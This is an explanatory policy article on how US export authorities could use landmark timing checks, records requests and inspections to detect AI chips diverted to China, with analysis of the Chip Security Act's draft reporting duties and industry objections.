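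A careful smuggler will also get undetermined results by slowing the chip's replies. If the owner doesn't answer the letter, or BIS can't confirm the answer, somebody has to examine the chips. These time limits give a smuggler up to 44 days before that happens. A company receiving 150 GPUs a day, roughly Megaspeed's average, could receive 6,600 in that time, so BIS should give customers of that size less than 30 days.

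BIS can act on a conflict sooner, after one repeat reading and a check of the landmark's coordinates, because network delay can't produce a conflict as long as BIS uses the physical limit on signal speed. If the whole region lies in permitted countries, the most likely cause is probably an outdated filing, as with the 80 GPUs that moved from Cyberjaya to Johor Bahru. An honest owner can send a corrected entry and a waybill within a day or two. But a corrected filing doesn't make the move lawful, so before closing the case BIS should check whether the move needed a licence, as it might have if the GPUs had gone to Thailand.

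BIS should respond fastest when repeated readings conflict with the declared site and point to China. It should get a second reading because a wrong landmark entry or a copied key could explain the first, but a landmark in Hanoi can confirm a result from Hong Kong within minutes. Once the result is confirmed, further delay mostly helps the smuggler. The inquiry shouldn't always begin with a letter to the owner, who may be part of the scheme and could move the servers or dissolve the company. BIS could first check for an authorisation covering China, then ask the exporter and the carrier what they know.

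Some conflicts fall between the last two rows. When the Tokyo chip answers Taipei in 10 ms, the filing is certainly wrong, but the chip could be anywhere in a region that includes both Japan's southern islands and Shanghai. BIS should treat this as urgent too. An honest owner can end the inquiry quickly by giving the chip's real site and letting a nearby landmark time the chip's replies.

### Numbers, resales and weak explanations

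The number of chips affects both the possible harm and the strength of the evidence. One slow GPU may be faulty or in a busy server. If 80 GPUs slow down together while the other 1,920 in the building don't, a change of internet provider is a poor explanation, and BIS shouldn't wait the full 30 days.

Most known smuggling schemes depend on resale, so a resold chip is probably more likely than others to be in the wrong place, although nobody has published a rate. The same location reading therefore deserves a quicker response after a recent resale.

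An owner's explanation can be better evidence than another reading. Suppose a chip has failed three tests and, as in the example with permanently slow routes, has a 42 per cent chance of being diverted. That is odds of about 0.73 to 1. The owner blames a damaged cable, and BIS checks whether other companies' machines nearby have slowed down too. Assume that such a check contradicts 80 per cent of smugglers' explanations and 10 per cent of honest owners' explanations. If it contradicts this one, the odds become

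0.73 × (0.80 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 5.9 to 1

which is a probability of about 85 per cent. If the explanation survives, the odds fall to

0.73 × (0.20 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.16 to 1

or about 14 per cent. The percentages for explanations are invented, and a clever smuggler will choose an excuse that is hard to check. Still, one letter and a look at the neighbours can do more here than a dozen further readings over the same slow route.

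### When the duty to inquire falls on a company

Exporters, as well as BIS, may have to ask questions. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, part of the Export Administration Regulations, lets an exporter rely on what a customer says unless there is a red flag. If there is one, the exporter has to look into the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers don't remove the concern, the exporter should hold off or take the matter to BIS.

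The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS may infer that awareness when a company wilfully avoids the facts. They also forbid a company from selling, financing or servicing an item if the company knows that someone has exported it illegally or is about to.

Suppose the Cyberjaya operator orders another 100 servers from the builder in Taiwan. If the builder has seen 80 of the operator's existing GPUs respond from near Hong Kong, it could hardly call the new order routine. It should ask about those 80 GPUs before repairing them or shipping anything. One undetermined result would be a much weaker warning, because tens of thousands of correctly declared chips might produce one. A year of undetermined results that the operator wouldn't discuss is closer to a red flag.

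The duty applies to information a company has and doesn't oblige anyone to run landmarks, so a seller that never measures where its chips are will come across fewer red flags than one that does. Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence will give Nvidia more data about its customers, and perhaps more questions to ask.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan has since offered versions of it as amendments to the annual defence bill. The drafts have come to allow more methods and more time. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up text from July 2025, extended the main deadline from 180 days to one year and added audits and company certifications to the permitted methods. It also removed a study of ways to alter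 how illicitly acquired chips work.

The fullest recent text is by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would let the Commerce Department accept any of four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved destination
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable
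- timed replies to a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware
- other methods, or combinations, that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern

Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and any others that Commerce adds. The requirements could vary by region and company, so Commerce could demand timed replies in Malaysia and audits in Gdansk, which would suit the strengths of each method.

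The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, they would fall as follows.

| Deadline | Date | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Report to Congress on the methods it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | 31 December 2027 | Issue the final rule and impose the requirement |
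| Two years | 31 December 2028 | Report on possible improvements |

Rehman thinks these periods are far too long, but notes that they are upper limits and that Commerce could move faster.

Under the amendment, Commerce "may" also keep a registry of each covered chip's location and current end user. The 2025 drafts would have let it demand this information only from companies with an export authorisation. The 2026 text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips, which would cover the resellers missing from today's filings. Even with that power, Commerce could have trouble getting the information from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur.

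### The event that triggers a report to BIS

The drafts differ most on when a company would have to tell BIS about a mismatch. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) would require the holder of a licence or other authorisation to report promptly if it obtains "credible information" that a chip is somewhere other than the location in the application, that it has gone to a different user, or that somebody has tampered with it or tried to. ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), a copy of the bill as introduced, has almost the same wording.

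Huizenga's June 2026 amendment has a different trigger. It would let Commerce's final rule require a report whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. Commerce would decide whether to impose this requirement, and the text doesn't make clear who would have to report.

The older trigger requires evidence that something is wrong, while the newer one could apply when there is no evidence that all is well, so the two would catch different cases.

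| Case | Report under the 2025 wording? | Report under the 2026 wording, if Commerce adopts the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberjaya GPU answers Hong Kong in 3 ms | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberjaya GPU turns up in Bangkok | Yes | No, if readings rule out China |
| Cyberjaya GPU goes to a new owner in the same building | Yes | No |
| Tokyo chip answers Osaka in 48 ms, month after month | Probably not | Yes |
| Gdansk chip answers a local landmark in 2 ms | No | Yes, unless Commerce accepts an audit there |

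Both wordings have flaws. The 2025 version never defines "credible information", and it depends on the application naming the right place. If the application for the Cyberjaya servers gives only the Singapore office, all 2,000 GPUs are literally "in a location other than the location specified". The 2025 version also creates no duty for chips that needed no authorisation when they left the factory. The 2026 version focuses on prohibited territory, so it misses an unlawful sale within Malaysia. It could also lead to reports about correctly declared chips that have bad connections. The repair period allows time to fix a broken server, but it doesn't help when the problem is Gdansk's location.

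A sensible rule could combine parts of both. Repeated conflicts would immediately count as credible information, wherever the chip seemed to be. A result that stayed undetermined would become reportable only after the owner had failed to explain it.

### The bill in the first week of December

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*). By July, supporters were trying to add it and two other export-control measures to the defence bill, a plan Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

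Senator Tim Scott's approval on 3 December cleared the way for the chip measures, and Faisal reported that the package could appear as soon as that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the package is one of the best vehicles the Chip Security Act could have. The Act could still be removed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. As of 5 December the Chip Security Act isn't law, and negotiators may still change the reporting duty.

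Its supporters don't all want the same precision. At the hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to. Building-level conflicts would matter little under a rule written for that purpose, although BIS would need them to enforce its licences within Malaysia or Brazil.

### Why timing comes first and inspection second

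*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 CSET study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, found that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The researchers rejected mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all of these fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

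The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria. This is stricter than the bill, which would accept a trusted company's statement that its chips are accounted for. If inventory software doesn't meet the criteria, a statement based on it probably shouldn't pass either.

In the study's cost simulations, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did, which is a strong reason to use timing as the first check. But a detection by a landmark is still only a lead, while an inspector may return with photographs, serial numbers and the name of the person who let them in. Feldgoise also says that timed replies have serious limitations. The study does not account for deterrence. Location checks would force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this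 would prevent.

### Checking an owner's answer

Requesting records is the natural first step because it is inexpensive and interrupts nobody's work. A waybill and a receiving report can resolve most mismatches caused by late filings, and a letter from the internet provider can explain a slow network route. Documents produced by the owner are weaker evidence, so BIS should try to get at least one from another party, preferably directly.

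A directed video call is useful for checking whether equipment is in a particular room. CSET's verdict on security is a good reason not to rely on video for routine verification. Video is more useful as a response to a flag, because the owner has less time to prepare and BIS already has a timing record to compare with the pictures. It can help close a case about a clerical mistake, but it shouldn't close one in which landmarks have placed the chips near Shenzhen.

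BIS could also use the short-notice returns to a US embassy that Avellar and Grunewald suggest for random checks, but choose the chips from the suspicious group. If half of the 80 slow GPUs were missing and BIS asked for five at random, the chance that at least one of the five was missing would be

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 per cent

If the buyer cooperated, a smuggler could pass this check by carrying five GPUs back from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in hand luggage, a flight of about four hours. BIS can make this harder by asking for more chips, shortening the deadline, and timing the rest of the group while the selected chips are in transit. But it should request only a modest number from owners it has little reason to suspect, because removing one GPU usually means shutting down a server with eight.

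A site visit gives the best evidence but is the hardest check to arrange. Transformer describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained", and in most countries its officers need the host government's cooperation. Visits should therefore be a last resort, reserved for repeated mismatches that point to China, large groups of mismatched chips whose owner can't explain the discrepancy, and sites near borders where timing will never be enough to settle the location.

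How much warning an owner gets before an audit matters as much as how much access the inspectors have. Rehman objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits, which an owner may be able to predict. An owner who knows the date can move evidence out of the building, or equipment into it, before the inspectors come.

### What the dummy servers would have passed

In the Super Micro case, labelled dummies allegedly stood in for servers already shipped to China. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, adds that the defendants staged the dummies in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. No court has yet tested these allegations.

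Someone can loosen a serial-number sticker with a hair dryer and move it to another chip, so the sticker doesn't prove which chip it is attached to. Moved stickers could fool an auditor on a video call as easily as an inspector on site, however many racks either of them chose to check.

An inspector has to run the machines to catch the substitution. The inspector could choose several servers, have the owner switch them on, connect a laptop by cable, and send each GPU a new random number to sign. A dummy returns nothing, unless it contains a hidden connection that forwards the number to the real GPU in China.

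Timing would expose that trick. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Cyberjaya, so forwarding the number there and back through fibre would add at least 25 ms. A GPU at the other end of a short cable would reply in the few milliseconds it takes to sign. The owner couldn't blame the public internet for the extra delay, because the test wouldn't use it.

The timing record could also have shown a problem before the visit. If an operator says that hundreds of servers are installed and running, hundreds of servers should respond to the landmarks. BIS should send the inspector back with a laptop if an inspection report lists the servers as present but no landmark can reach any of them.

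### The industry's objections and some answers

Representative Foster says Nvidia privately said it could meet the bill's tracking requirements, but the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, doubts that they are feasible. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America.

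Foster has an interest in the bill and is recalling a conversation, so the account is weak evidence on its own. But Nvidia's conduct supports it. Less than three weeks after the magazine's article, the company offered Fleet Intelligence to customers as a way to verify the identity and location of their chips, which makes it hard to maintain that location can't be verified at all. The association's word "untested" is easier to defend, because nobody has published error rates for honest chips, and the bill's one-year deadline leaves little time to measure them.

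The Congressional Budget Office estimates that extra staff at BIS will cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031, and expects the cost to private companies to stay below $214 million a year. Both sides should be careful with these figures. The second covers only requests for information from companies that don't need a licence. It excludes the cost of fitting and running a security mechanism, because new licence conditions don't count as mandates under the law that governs these estimates. The office also doesn't list following up alerts among the new employees' tasks. If the system produced thousands of flags, the ten new employees, who would also be writing regulations and processing licences, would soon fall behind.

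The June amendment offers companies some relief. Commerce couldn't use it to require physical changes to hardware, and could waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness. On another page about the bill, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund argues that verification would help exporters, because BIS could approve more sales if it could detect diversion, instead of restricting whole regions. The amendment asks Commerce to recommend ways to loosen controls on chips with security mechanisms, but doesn't require it to loosen any.

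The most technically substantive objection is about security. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) raises concerns about the trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that keeps its keys and guards customers' data. CSET considered adding location checks in three places. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure, while new hardware is the most secure but can't help with chips already sold. CSET chose firmware, the built-in code that controls the chip, as the compromise. R Street argues that this would open a network path into the trusted execution environment, which is supposed to be sealed off, and that the 39 to 500 landmarks would also become targets.

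The first danger depends on the design. If the server's main processor handles the network, as the IAPS implementation note proposes, the protected area only has to sign a number and doesn't need its own connection. Any code that accepts outside input can still contain a flaw, so independent testers should examine it before Commerce requires it on every exported chip. The second danger matters for the graded scheme because an attack that overwhelms a landmark could make thousands of correctly declared chips appear slow or unresponsive at once. BIS should pause the 30-day clock for all of them until the landmark recovers.

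R Street also warns that smugglers could keep chips in places where the estimates are ambiguous. This tactic would work under a rule that closed every undetermined case without examining a chip.

Foreign customers may distrust location verification altogether. CSIS, a Washington think tank, asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, as Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Nvidia denies that its chips contain either feature.

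The bill provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a mechanism that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The clause doesn't ban Commerce from requiring one under its other powers, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the text when it replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and back doors. A foreign buyer's lawyer would notice the difference, and Congress could remove the doubt by changing "direct" to "permit".
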